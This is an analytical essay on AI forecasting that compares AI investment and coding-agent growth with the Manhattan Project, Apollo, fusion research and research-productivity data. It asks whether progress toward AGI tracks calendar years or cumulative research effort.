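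Counting only people may miss a new source of research labor. Researchers at AI companies now hand much of their programming to *coding agents*, AI systems that write and run code on their own for minutes or hours. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had recently been doubling roughly every month. If that rate continued for a year, their use would grow about 4,000-fold, which would be the example Sevilla lacked of an input growing faster than training compute.

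Other OpenAI figures fit this pace. *How agents are transforming work* reports that the median amount of text Codex, the company's coding agent, produced per user in the research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025, or nearly six doublings in seven months. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of agent time a day, and the heaviest tenth more than $7,000.

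Epoch's figure measures the use of agents, valued at API prices, not the work done. Those prices are what an outside customer would pay, which may differ from what the agents cost OpenAI to run. If researchers switch to a more expensive model, or let an agent try a failing task ten times instead of once, the figure rises even if they get nothing more done. Epoch fitted separate trends to different stretches of the data, so the monthly doubling describes only the latest stretch. It can't continue for long, because the world's capacity to run AI agents grew only 4.6-fold in the past year. Monthly doubling is possible only while agents start from a small share of the available chips.

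OpenAI has a measure that looks more like labor, the total hours that agents run, counted in eight-hour workdays. Until June 2026, agents ran for fewer total hours than the people in OpenAI's research organization worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday.

How much this adds to research labor depends on how much an agent's workday is worth relative to a human's. If the two are worth the same, total labor per human researcher more than doubled in under three months, from less than 2 workdays to 4.1. If an agent's workday is worth a tenth of a human's, the total rose by 19% to 31%, from between 1.0 and 1.1 workdays to 1.31.

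OpenAI's data don't show which value is closer. Agents have been succeeding at harder tasks, and they can write code much faster than a person. But they still need supervision. Over the past six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. High-level planning makes up very little of what agents produce. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure, so the human side of the ratio is broad. OpenAI cautions that the measures that are easiest to collect, such as the amount of code written, are hard to interpret because nobody knows how they relate to research progress.

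Agents count as research labor when they finish work that a researcher would otherwise have done. But they run on chips already included in the compute figures, so a forecaster who adds agents to the number of researchers should subtract their computation from the compute total to avoid counting it twice. The monthly doubling also can't serve as the growth rate of all research labor, because people still do a large part of the work and their numbers grow far more slowly. Whether agents speed up research is a separate question.

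The inputs that clearly grow several-fold a year are training compute, the leading labs' compute budgets and the output of AI chips. Agent use has grown even faster, but from a low base and for less than a year. Staff at a young company like Anthropic can triple in a year, but capex and OpenAI's staff grow by about 70% a year, and the research field as a whole probably grows more slowly.

All of these inputs are growing, but the differences in their growth rates compound into enormous gaps over a decade. In ten years, an input that grows fivefold a year increases by a factor of nearly 10 million, one that grows 2.5-fold a year by about 9,500, and one that grows 1.7-fold a year by about 200. At the 11% a year that Davidson estimated for researchers, the field would be less than three times as large after a decade, and it would do only slightly more work each year than the year before.

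## Were Apollo and fusion fixed-effort programs?

Neither Apollo nor the Manhattan Project was a fixed-effort program. In their early years, both grew about as fast as AI investment is growing now, or faster. But their growth ended well before they reached their goals, whereas AI investment is still growing. American fusion research doesn't fit the label well either, because its budget rose steeply in the 1970s and then shrank over the next two decades.

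### Two crash programs, year by year

Monthly spending on the Manhattan Project rose from $2 million in January 1943 to $68 million in November, doubling about every two months. These figures come from the official history *The New World*, which the historian Stan Norris quotes in a comment on Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013). Growth then largely stopped, and spending stayed between $46 million and $111 million a month from December 1943 until the first bomb test in July 1945.

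The Manhattan Project's staff grew just as abruptly. In late 1942 the project existed mostly on paper, and 22 months later it had 125,310 employees. Because workers at the big sites kept leaving and being replaced, Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people worked on the bomb before the war ended.

The yearly figures usually cited for Apollo come from a NASA table, which *Costs of Apollo and the Shuttle Program* reproduces. They are for fiscal years, which then began in July, so the Moon landing on July 20, 1969 fell in the first month of fiscal 1970.

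| Program and year | Spending at the time | Compared with the year before |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, August to December 1942 | $16 million | – |
| Manhattan Project, 1943 | $345 million | 21× (1942 covers only five months) |
| Manhattan Project, 1944 | $939 million | 2.7× |
| Manhattan Project, 1945 | $610 million | 0.65× |
| Manhattan Project, 1946 | $281 million | 0.46× |
| Apollo, fiscal 1962 | $160 million | – |
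| Apollo, fiscal 1963 | $617 million | 3.9× |
| Apollo, fiscal 1964 | $2.3 billion | 3.7× |
| Apollo, fiscal 1965 | $2.6 billion | 1.2× |
| Apollo, fiscal 1966 | $3.0 billion | 1.1× |
| Apollo, fiscal 1969 | $2.0 billion | a third below 1966 |

The early Apollo figures are unreliable. Dreier (2019), in *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap*, rebuilt the program's accounts from NASA's budget submissions and advises against using this table at all. The table shows no spending on the Saturn I rocket before fiscal 1964, although the rocket first flew in 1961. Its 1962 figures include tests that NASA had proposed but apparently never paid for. It also leaves out all indirect costs, such as launch sites and civil servants' salaries.

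Apollo's true growth was therefore probably slower than the nearly fourfold rate in the table. NASA's whole budget rose from $500 million in 1960 to $5.2 billion in 1965, according to *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*, which is about 1.6-fold a year. Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, finds that funding for Apollo itself rose tenfold in its first few years. That is 2.2-fold a year if it took three years, or 1.8-fold if it took four. NASA's own staff grew more slowly, from about 10,000 in 1960 to nearly 35,000 in 1964, or 37% a year.

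Capital spending by the big cloud companies has been growing about 1.7-fold a year, much like NASA's budget in the early 1960s. Training compute has grown fivefold a year, which is faster than Apollo's spending grew but not faster than the Manhattan Project's in 1943. AI's growth has lasted longer than either program's. The Manhattan Project's surge lasted about a year and Apollo's about five, whereas training compute has been doubling every six months or so since around 2010.

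### What was fixed

The Manhattan Project had a fixed goal of building a nuclear bomb, and Apollo had a fixed goal of landing Americans on the Moon and bringing them home. The Congressional Research Service's 2009 report *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* describes both goals as clear and singular.

Apollo also had a deadline and a nearly fixed budget. In 1961, NASA first projected a cost of $10 billion, then $13 billion, but its administrator, James Webb, told Congress to expect more than $20 billion. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*, which uses Dreier's accounts, gives a final cost of $25.8 billion, about 30% above Webb's figure.

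The Manhattan Project's budget was far from fixed. The original estimate for 1942 to 1944 was about $148 million, but the project spent $1.3 billion, nearly nine times as much. In February 1944, congressional leaders who knew almost nothing about the work effectively gave the War Department a blank check.

Spending on a project like Apollo usually peaks before the project reaches its goal, because development costs more than the operations that follow. Apollo's spending peaked three years before the first landing. The Manhattan Project and Apollo therefore both succeeded when their cumulative effort was growing slowly. The Manhattan Project's cumulative spending doubled about 4.5 times in 1943, 1.9 times in 1944 and only 0.4 times in the first seven months of 1945. Apollo had cost about $290 billion in 2025 dollars by the first landing, and never more than about $42 billion in one year, so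 its cumulative spending rose by less than 17%, or 0.23 doublings, in the year before the landing.

A forecaster who applied the log-uniform prior to the Manhattan Project would have thought a bomb about 11 times as likely in 1943 as in those seven months of 1945. That would have been absurd, because the money spent in 1943 went into factories that had not yet made enough material for a bomb. AI investment has a similar delay, since a half-built data center adds to capital spending but can't yet be used to train models.

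The log-uniform prior is also meant for goals whose difficulty nobody knows to within a factor of ten. Apollo was not such a goal. NASA's leaders thought the task was enormous but within their technological and financial reach, and Webb's estimate turned out to be fairly close.

Counting years works no better for these programs. Davidson's list of ambitious technologies gives the atom bomb 15 years, from 1930 to 1945, but nearly all the money came in the last two and a half. A calendar-time base rate weights 1935, before the discovery of nuclear fission, the same as 1944. Critics of the calendar method are right that years are a poor measure of the effort put into the older crash programs, but wrong if they say that effort was steady.

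#### A steadier Moon program

NASA's current Moon program, Artemis, is closer to a fixed-effort program. According to Dreier, it received the same amount of money each year for most of its existence, whatever problems it faced. Since 2017 its funding has averaged about $6 billion a year, adjusted for inflation, compared with Apollo's peak of $42 billion. NASA now plans the first Artemis landing for 2028.

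If Artemis meets that date, it will have taken 11 years and cost about $105 billion. Apollo took eight years from Kennedy's commitment and cost about $290 billion. Artemis, the steadier program, would take longer, as an effort-based forecast predicts, but would cost only about a third as much.

Artemis can cost less than Apollo because it started with rockets, launch sites, commercial suppliers and the knowledge that a landing is possible, none of which NASA had in 1961. Equal spending therefore doesn't produce equal progress in different programs, even when they have the same goal. Any forecast that applies an old program's success rate per dollar to AI has this problem, and the goals of those programs are much less alike.

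### How AI spending compares in size

The largest AI investors now spend far more each year than the US government spent on either crash program. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds up the capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The total was about $150 billion in both 2022 and 2023, rose to $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025, and is forecast to reach $755 billion in 2026. The 2025 total is lower than Epoch AI's figure of nearly half a trillion dollars, partly because the paper uses Microsoft's and Oracle's fiscal years, which end in June and May respectively.

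All of Apollo cost about $309 billion in 2025 dollars. The Manhattan Project cost $22 billion in 2008 dollars, or a little over $30 billion today. The five companies' capital spending for 2026 would be more than twice the cost of both programs combined.

Such conversions are rough, especially for Apollo. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) estimated Apollo's cost at $98 billion in 2008 dollars, which would be only about $150 billion today. The CRS relied on the table that Dreier criticizes and adjusted for economy-wide inflation, while Dreier used an index for aerospace projects. The capex forecast for 2026 is larger than either estimate.

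Shares of GDP avoid the choice of price index, but they raise the question of what to count as AI investment.

| What is counted | When | Share of US GDP | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | peak year | 0.4% | Congressional Research Service |
| Apollo, without indirect costs | fiscal 1966 | 0.4% | Congressional Research Service |
| All of NASA | peak of the Apollo years | 0.8% | Berg and Ho |
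| AI data centers, chips and networking in the United States | first quarter of 2026 | 0.8% | Juniewicz |
| Worldwide capex of five technology companies | 2025 | 1.2% | Wachter and Wachter |
| The same companies' capex | 2026 forecast | 2.4% | Wachter and Wachter |
| All US investment in software, computers and data center buildings | around the end of 2025 | 3.5% | Apricitas |

The Congressional Research Service names 1946 as the Manhattan Project's peak year, which must be a mistake. Spending that year was less than a third of the 1944 level, and a study by the think tank Brookings also gives 1944 as the peak. The 0.4% figure is right for 1944.

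The highest figure in the table, from Apricitas' *America's $1T AI Gamble* (2026), is a poor measure of AI investment because about 70% of it is investment in software of every kind, including payroll systems and video games. The capex figures are better, but they include Amazon's warehouses and compare companies' worldwide spending with one country's GDP.

The narrowest measure of AI investment is probably the fairest. Epoch AI's *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz 2026) counts only investment inside the United States and excludes the spending on computers that the trend before the boom would have predicted. By this measure, AI investment's share of the economy in early 2026 was about twice Apollo's peak share and equal to that of NASA as a whole.

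#### Size and growth

AI's larger spending doesn't mean that its effort is growing faster. If the five companies had spent ten times as much in every year since 2022, their cumulative spending would be ten times larger but would have doubled the same number of times, which is what counts under the log-uniform prior. The amount spent matters only because it shows which levels of effort developers have already tried without success.

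From 2022 to 2025 the five companies spent $912 billion. Another $755 billion in 2026 would add 0.87 doublings to that total. Spending $755 billion again in 2027 would match their annual record but add only 0.54 doublings, because the total would already be larger.

*How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) considers a US government project that spends as large a share of GDP as NASA did at its peak, or about $244 billion a year. US companies were already on course to spend roughly that much on Nvidia's AI hardware. Much of the project's benefit would come from pooling chips that companies would have bought anyway, which the paper estimates would give the largest project four to five times as much compute. This gain of about two doublings could happen only once. After that, the project would grow only as fast as the supply of chips and money allowed.

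#### Capex is not a development budget

The money in these comparisons also pays for different things. Apollo's budget went to landing people on the Moon, but only about a fifth of the world's AI compute goes to research at the five leading labs, by the previous section's rough estimate. If the same share of AI investment supports that research, spending on it is about 0.16% of US GDP on Juniewicz's measure and 0.5% on the 2026 capex forecast. Apollo and the Manhattan Project each peaked at about 0.4%, so AI research may be a smaller effort than either or a slightly larger one, depending on the measure.

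If this comparison counts the Manhattan Project's buildings and machines, it should also count AI's. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) shows that 73% of the project's money went to buildings and machines, mostly factories to make uranium and plutonium. The Los Alamos laboratory, where scientists designed the bomb, took 4%, and a separate research budget took another 4%. Wellerstein suggests that the project was arguably more industrial production than scientific research.

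The better distinction is what the construction was for. The factories at Oak Ridge and Hanford were built only to make material for the bomb, which could not have been made without them. A data center may train a new model one month and serve an old one the next, and its owner can make money without getting closer to AGI.

### The fusion plan of 1976

Fusion research offers a more direct test of effort-based forecasting because its managers once published such a forecast. In 1976 the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which then ran federal energy research, set out five possible funding paths, called Logics. Its *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* gives a date on each path except the lowest-funded for a demonstration reactor, which would show that fusion could supply electricity commercially.

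| Path | How the government funds the work | Demonstration reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Logic I | Research continues at an arbitrary level | perhaps never |
| Logic II | Budgets grow moderately, and new projects wait for money | early 21st century |
| Logic III | Budgets are ample but limited, and projects start when the science justifies them | 1998 |
| Logic IV | Many problems are tackled at once, and money is a secondary concern | early to mid-1990s |
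| Logic V | The government meets every reasonable request at once | around 1990 |

ERDA estimated that the whole effort from fiscal 1978 on would cost about $15 billion in 1978 dollars. With that money, a reactor could start up between 1993 and 2005, depending on early funding and progress. The planners worked out Logic III in detail as their reference case.

This is an effort-based forecast, but unlike Shulman and Davidson, ERDA thought it knew roughly how much effort the goal required, so the date depended mainly on how quickly Congress supplied the money. Logic I is an exception, because ERDA thought that research on such a low budget might never lead to a practical power system, rather than just taking longer to produce one. That seems reasonable for a program that needs a few very large machines, since a budget too small to build the next one can pay for decades of research without leading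 to a reactor.

According to ERDA, the dates depended on money, but also on results in physics and engineering and on how much risk the program would accept in starting one machine before the previous one had been shown to work. More money could reduce that risk by paying for parallel work, while a faster schedule could increase it. ERDA wrote that it could not calculate the net effect.

#### What happened to the money

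The plan looked promising at first. Budgets had risen sharply during the energy crisis, and work had begun at Princeton on a large machine called the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor. A tokamak holds hot fuel inside a ring-shaped magnetic field. In October 1980 President Carter signed a law that called for a 20-year, $20 billion effort to build a demonstration plant around the end of the century.

The government never carried out that law. *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (Dean, 2004) describes how budgets fell after the energy crisis ended and the Reagan administration took office. The United States built no major magnetic fusion machine after the one at Princeton, so the program never reached the later steps in ERDA's plan.

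In 1990 a panel of government advisers set a new target of 2025 for a demonstration plant, assuming that the yearly budget would rise from $318 million to $620 million by fiscal 1996. Congress provided $244 million that year and $225 million the next. It also ordered the Princeton machine to close and told the Energy Department to concentrate on science instead of a schedule for producing power, which left the program without a target date.

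The estimated time to the reactor rose from 22 years in the 1976 reference case to 35 years in the 1990 panel's estimate. Someone who looked only at these estimates might conclude that fusion was getting harder.

To spend the planned $15 billion on fusion between fiscal 1978 and 1998, the government would have needed to provide about $700 million a year in 1978 dollars. The 1997 budget was worth roughly $100 million in 1978 dollars, about a seventh of that. At the 1997 rate, the program would have taken 150 years to spend the planned total.

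### Was money the reason for fusion's delay?

Lack of money explains why the United States didn't build the machines in the plan, but it doesn't follow that the machines would have worked on schedule. Nobody tested the $15 billion estimate, which came from the people who wanted the money. The best-known account of the shortfall is by Dean, who chaired the committee behind the 1976 plan and wrote his history for Fusion Power Associates, a group that promotes fusion. He may be right about the budgets but too confident about what larger ones would have achieved.

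Cost estimates for new technologies can be badly wrong. If ERDA's estimate had been too low by the same factor as the Manhattan Project's, the real cost would have been about $130 billion. Even at $700 million a year, spending that much would have taken nearly two centuries.

Fusion researchers had been too optimistic before. In the 1950s they found that hot fuel was much harder to hold in a magnetic field than they had hoped, and they had to develop a new branch of physics to understand why. Dean reports that confinement in tokamaks later improved several million-fold over two decades, and that by the mid-1990s the Princeton machine and a European one had produced more than 10 million watts of fusion power. But the machines could do so for only a few seconds, and a power plant has to run continuously.

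Laser fusion, which uses a powerful beam to crush a fuel pellet until it ignites, is a partial test of how fusion progresses when it is funded. American laser fusion fared much better than magnetic fusion in competing for funding because the Energy Department's defense programs paid for it. In 2004, planners at the National Ignition Facility, a multibillion-dollar laser in California, aimed to ignite a pellet around 2010. The facility succeeded about 12 years late, in December 2022, when a pellet released more energy than the laser had delivered to it. Since the government had paid for the laser, the delay suggests that the physics was harder than the planners expected. This is only one case, though, and a laser built mainly for weapons research is not a step in ERDA's plan.

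American budgets also cover only part of the effort. In 1976 ERDA estimated that the United States accounted for about a third of the world's fusion work, measured in years of labor. Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union had their own large machines, and their funding did not depend on Congress. A forecaster who attributes fusion's delay to American budgets alone has to explain why nobody else built a demonstration reactor either.

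Fusion's record therefore supports a moderate version of the effort-based argument. The years after 1980 are weaker evidence of difficulty than they would be if ERDA had received the money it asked for. A forecast that uses fusion as a precedent for AGI and counts some 70 failed yearly trials overstates how much the field has tried. But the years after 1980 are still some evidence of difficulty, because researchers spent billions of dollars and met problems they hadn't foreseen.

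### Differences that remain after counting effort

Apollo's planners knew much more about what they needed than AI developers do. They could design rockets and spacecraft using physics they already understood and estimate the cost of each part. The basic physics of the atom bomb was also widely known before the war ended, and the hardest secrets concerned chemistry, metals and engineering. Fusion researchers had to discover how their fuel behaved during the program. AGI is closer to fusion, and its requirements may be even less certain. Webb's estimate for Apollo was off by about 30%, while Davidson's range for the computation that AGI might need covers 20 orders of magnitude.

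With a range that wide, growth matters more for AGI than it did for Apollo. Once Congress had given Webb the money he asked for, another tenfold increase would have barely improved the chance of a landing.

Apollo also had an end point that everyone could recognize. After six landings, NASA told Congress that the program had met its objectives and asked for no Apollo money for fiscal 1974. People still disagree about what would count as AGI, so they could disagree about whether a trial had succeeded. Companies also have no obvious point at which to stop spending, since a system that met one definition of AGI would probably attract more investment.

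The other large difference is that the government was the customer for both the bomb and the Moon landing, and neither had to make a profit. At their peaks, the Manhattan Project took 1% of federal spending and Apollo 2.2%. Fusion also depended on Congress for funding, but its eventual customers were electricity companies, so it had to be cheap as well as technically feasible.

The Congressional Research Service found a similar problem across federal energy research, which received $118 billion in 2008 dollars over 35 years. That was more than its figure for Apollo, but the money served several goals that sometimes conflicted, and success depended on whether private companies would buy the results.

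AI companies can sell each model they build on the way to AGI and use the revenue to build the next, whereas NASA could not fund the Moon landing by selling intermediate results. This could let AI spending grow well beyond the share of GDP that Congress was willing to spend on Apollo. But relying on revenue also means that the spending has to produce a return. Wachter and Wachter argue that the five big investors risk bankruptcy if their profits don't grow in line with their capital spending. Private money also funded a boom on this scale in the late 1990s, when telecommunications companies' investment reached about 1.5% of US GDP and then collapsed.

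## Do growing inputs bring results sooner in other fields?

Research effort has grown for decades in computing, farming and medicine, and results there have almost certainly come sooner than they would have with level funding, though not in proportion to the effort. Progress in most of these fields stayed roughly steady or slowed while the number of researchers multiplied, which suggests that each advance makes the next one harder.

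### More researchers for the same progress

The best-known evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (working paper 2017, final version 2020). They divide a field's rate of progress by its number of researchers and call the result *research productivity*. If a field needs twice as many researchers to improve by the same percentage each year, its research productivity has halved.

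Nobody has good counts of researchers for most fields, so Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by the average wage of college graduates. The result is the number of researchers the money could have hired, even if some of it went on equipment. This also gives less weight to less talented researchers, since they earn less.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses Moore's law as its main example. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, which is growth of roughly 35% a year. Over the same period, research effort rose 18-fold, measured by the combined research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 companies that make chip-making equipment. That figure depends on how much of a conglomerate's research counts as chip research, and other reasonable choices give increases between 8-fold and 26-fold.

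The results for crops vary more. Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, while research on better seeds grew between 6-fold and 23-fold from 1969 to 2009. If research on pesticides and other crop protection is included, total research grew much less, and research productivity rose slightly for cotton.

For medicine, Bloom and colleagues measured effort by the number of publications about a disease and progress by the years of life saved. Publications on clinical trials for heart disease grew 24-fold, while the years of life saved showed no large trend. Cancer research became more productive from 1975 to the mid-1980s and less productive after that. In 1985, each publication on a cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people, but by 2006 the figure was just over one. So returns in a field can rise for a while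 before they fall.

| Field | Period | Growth in research effort | Growth per year | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18× | 6.8% | 18× |
| Corn (seed research) | 1969–2009 | 23× | 7.8% | 52× |
| Soybeans (seed research) | 1969–2009 | 23× | 7.9% | 19× |
| Cotton (seed research) | 1969–2009 | 11× | 5.9% | 4× |
| Wheat (seed research) | 1969–2009 | 6× | 4.5% | 12× |
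| Cancer (clinical trials) | 1975–2006 | 14× | 8.5% | 5× |
| Heart disease (clinical trials) | 1968–2011 | 24× | 7.1% | 25× |
| New drugs | 1970–2014 | 9× | 6.0% | 5× |
| US economy | since the 1930s | 23× | 4.3% | 41× |

### Why steady progress takes growing effort

Bloom and colleagues show that a simple model fits this pattern. Let *A* be the level of a technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip, and *S* the number of researchers. Then

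growth rate of *A* = α × *A*^(−β) × *S*,

where α is a constant and β measures how quickly the work gets harder as the technology improves. If β is zero, a fixed number of researchers can produce the same percentage growth forever. If β is positive, every improvement reduces what each researcher adds, and a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower growth. To keep *A* growing at a constant rate, *S* has to grow too, and the two rates are linked:

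growth rate of *A* = growth rate of *S* / β.

For chips, β is about 0.2. Each doubling of the transistor count took about 15% more researchers than the one before, so the number needed grew roughly 18-fold over about 21 doublings. For the US economy as a whole, β is 3.4, so every time productivity doubles, it takes about ten times as many researchers to keep it growing at the same rate. Chips therefore have unusually mild diminishing returns. Research productivity in chips still fell quickly because the industry doubled the transistor count so many times.

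The model implies that if the chip industry had kept its 1971 workforce, the transistor count would have doubled about 10 times by 2014 instead of 21, and reaching the actual 2014 level would have taken about 250 years instead of 43. Growing inputs therefore brought results much sooner, although it took 18 times as many researchers to get about twice as many doublings.

The same equation implies that once a field has put in much more effort than it started with, each doubling of cumulative effort multiplies *A* by the same factor, 2^(1/β), which is about 32 for chips and 1.2 for the economy. This gives the log-uniform prior some support that doesn't rest on a forecaster's ignorance. If AGI requires a level of technology that nobody knows to within several orders of magnitude, then equal proportional gains per doubling of effort imply a roughly equal chance of success per doubling.

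In this model, the long-run speed of progress depends on how fast effort grows, not on its size. If a field's effort grows 14% a year instead of 7%, the field improves twice as fast. But in the fields Bloom and colleagues studied, effort grew by no more than about 9% a year, far more slowly than AI capex or training compute. They warn that when a field tries to double its research within a year, the new researchers may duplicate each other's work or be less able than those already there. They expect these problems to be milder when growth is gradual, but AI's growth is not gradual. The value of β for AI is also unknown.

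### Drug discovery as a count of successes

Drug discovery is a closer match for AGI than chips or crops, which improve by degrees, because a drug either wins approval or doesn't. In a 2012 paper summarized in Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2*, the drug-industry analyst Jack Scannell and colleagues found that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950. In a later essay for the OECD, Scannell puts the total fall at roughly a hundredfold, after adjusting for inflation. The trend is known as Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards).

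Bloom and colleagues found a smaller decline. In their data, research productivity fell 11-fold from 1970 to 2007, whereas halving every nine years would have meant a 17-fold fall. One reason is that they adjust spending for wages, which rose faster than prices, so a given rise in spending bought fewer extra researchers. Approvals picked up after 2007, and by 2014 productivity was down only fivefold from 1970.

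More recent figures are mixed. The consulting firm Deloitte follows the 20 largest drug companies, and its *Be brave, be bold* (2025) puts the average cost of developing a drug at $2.23 billion in 2024, up from the year before. Spending on research has grown 6.4% a year since 2020, down from 7.7% in the seven years before. Deloitte's *Navigating the GLP-1 boom* (2026) reports that the forecast return on this research rose from 1.2% in 2022 to 7.0% in 2025. But without the new obesity and diabetes drugs known as GLP-1s, the 2025 figure would have been only 2.9%, and a few very profitable drugs don't show that discovery has become easier.

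Drug approvals are still coming quickly. Brooks (2026), in *FDA News Recap*, counts 22 new therapies approved in the United States in the third quarter of 2026, the busiest quarter of the year so far. A single quarter can't show whether Eroom's law has ended.

Drug research effort grew ninefold between 1970 and 2014, but the number of new drugs a year less than doubled. A forecaster in 1970 who foresaw the growth in effort and assumed a constant number of drugs per unit of research would have expected nine times as many new drugs a year by 2014. A forecast of no change in the yearly number would have been much more accurate.

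Counting doublings fits the drug record as well as counting years does, so the record doesn't help to choose between them. Research effort grew about 6% a year, so cumulative effort doubled roughly every 12 years throughout the period. If each doubling yields about as many drugs as the last, the number of drugs per year should stay level. Cotton-Barratt's model of a research field, in which researchers solve the easiest problems first, predicts this. The record is still strong evidence against a constant chance of success per dollar.

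### Are ideas really getting harder to find?

Some economists accept that research spending has risen and growth hasn't, but disagree about why. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed the patents of US firms over 45 years. They found that patents per unit of research have increased and that firms that patent more still grow faster, but that the growth patents don't account for has declined.

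Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, a magazine article about an earlier version of the study, reports that the average firm's ratio of patents to research spending has risen 50% since 1977. The data are too noisy to be sure that the ratio has risen, but it clearly hasn't collapsed. Firms could be patenting smaller ideas, so Fort and colleagues also looked at *breakthrough patents*, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Firms now produce three times as many of these per research dollar as in 1977.

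The article attributes the problem to markets, citing other studies which found that less productive firms have been gaining market share from more productive ones, so good inventions spread less than they used to. Similarly, better seeds won't raise crop yields if farmers don't plant them. This is a fair criticism of the crop data, because Bloom and colleagues measured farmers' actual yields.

That argument is much less convincing for chips. The number of transistors that fit on a chip doesn't depend on which company gains market share, and keeping that number doubling still took 18 times as many researchers. The number of patents depends on what companies find worth protecting as well as on how much they invent.

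In Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, an early reader of the working paper questioned whether steady progress should mean constant percentage growth. Bloom and colleagues partly agree, writing that a more accurate title would ask whether *exponential growth* is getting harder to achieve. The choice of benchmark matters a lot for chips. The transistor count rose about 3 million-fold while effort rose 18-fold, so each researcher now adds over 100,000 times as many transistors as in 1971.

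Measuring growth in percentages matters much less for corn. Yields roughly doubled while their percentage growth more than halved, so the yearly gain in bushels stayed about level even as seed research grew 23-fold. The drug and mortality figures don't use percentage growth, and they also show a fall in research productivity.

If Fort and colleagues are right, growing investment may produce new AI ideas faster than the figures from Bloom and colleagues suggest. But neither side disputes that research effort has grown, and that growth matters more for choosing a reference class.

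### Growth is normal

In most of the fields studied here, effort was growing the whole time. US research effort has grown about 4.3% a year since the 1930s, and at that rate a field doubles its cumulative effort about every 16 years. A fixed-effort program in its 71st year would need another 70 years to double its cumulative effort.

A calendar-time base rate from fields with growing inputs already includes the effect of that growth. If a technology took 75 years while its field was growing, it would probably have taken longer with constant effort. The fair comparison is therefore between AI's growth and typical growth, rather than zero growth. This is why Davidson allows for an *expected growth rate* when he converts years into effort.

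It is harder to establish how much growth a particular base rate includes. The growth of national research spending since the 1930s is weak evidence about the older technologies on Davidson's list, such as the steam engine, or about Apollo's short surge. The 4.3% figure is more useful as a rough average for modern research than as a description of any one program.

### Do years or effort predict better?

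Engineers have argued about a similar question since 1936, when Theodore Wright noticed that airplanes became cheaper to build as factories made more of them. Under *Wright's law*, which generalizes this observation, a product's cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The rival forecast, a generalized form of Moore's law, is that cost falls by a constant percentage each year, regardless of production.

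In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared these and several other formulas on 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminum, beer and solar panels, using between 10 and 39 years of cost and production data for each. They tested the formulas by *hindcasting*, which means fitting each formula to the data up to some past date and checking its forecasts against what happened next.

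Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined time and cumulative production fitted the past well. But because it couldn't reliably separate the two effects, it forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison.

The two laws nearly tied because production of most of these technologies grew roughly exponentially, an explanation the economist Devendra Sahal had given in 1979. If cumulative production of solar panels doubles every three years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, then the cost also falls by 20% every three years. Both laws describe the same curve, so no amount of such data can show which one is right.

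Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts only if the growth of production changes. If solar production started doubling every year, Wright's law would predict a 20% fall in cost each year, while Moore's law would still predict a fall of about 7%. After nine years, the cost would be down 87% according to Wright's law and 49% according to Moore's. Nagy and colleagues had too few examples of production departing from exponential growth to test this.

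Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, reached much the same result with 51 products. They recommend using time for forecasts in which growth continues as usual, because it is just as accurate and doesn't require predicting future production. Cumulative production is more useful for asking what would happen if a government changed the growth rate, but only if production causes costs to fall. They also cite studies that favor time, in which technologies improved without much production, or costs fell exponentially although patenting in the field didn't grow exponentially.

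The disagreement about AGI has the same structure. If effort in older research fields grew steadily, a rate per year and a rate per doubling of effort fit their history equally well, and either works for forecasting another field with typical growth. AI's inputs are growing far faster, so the two rates give very different forecasts, and forecasters can't tell from the history of steadily growing fields which one to trust.

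### A wartime experiment

To separate the effects of time and effort, researchers need a case in which production changed abruptly for reasons unrelated to cost. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses American military production during the Second World War. US defense spending rose almost 30-fold between 1940 and 1942, and orders later leveled off and fell as military needs changed.

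The war also makes it easier to tell whether higher production lowers costs. In peacetime, falling costs can also raise production, because cheaper products sell better. In 1943 an Army review board wrote that in war "the criterion is not low costs but victory". The wartime government bought weapons mainly because it needed them, so falling costs had less effect on how many it ordered.

Production of Ford's M-20 armored car began in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September, and had dropped sharply by the following spring. The labor needed per car kept falling more or less continuously, even after monthly output dropped. It followed the total number of cars built much more closely than the number built each month.

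Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer assembled three datasets. The first gives the monthly hours of labor per unit for 152 series of airplanes, ships and Ford products. The second gives the cost of 523 military products at two dates, early and late in the war, and draws partly on a formerly classified handbook from the National Archives. The third contains price indices for War Department contracts. For each dataset, they estimated how much costs fell when cumulative production grew, and how much they fell each month regardless. They call the first effect *experience* and treat the second as the effect of time.

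| Measure of cost | Average fall per month | Fall per doubling of cumulative production | Share credited to experience | Share credited to time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of labor, 152 series | 6.6% | 14% | 67% | 33% |
| Cost per unit, 523 products | 0.8% | 4% | 40% | 60% |
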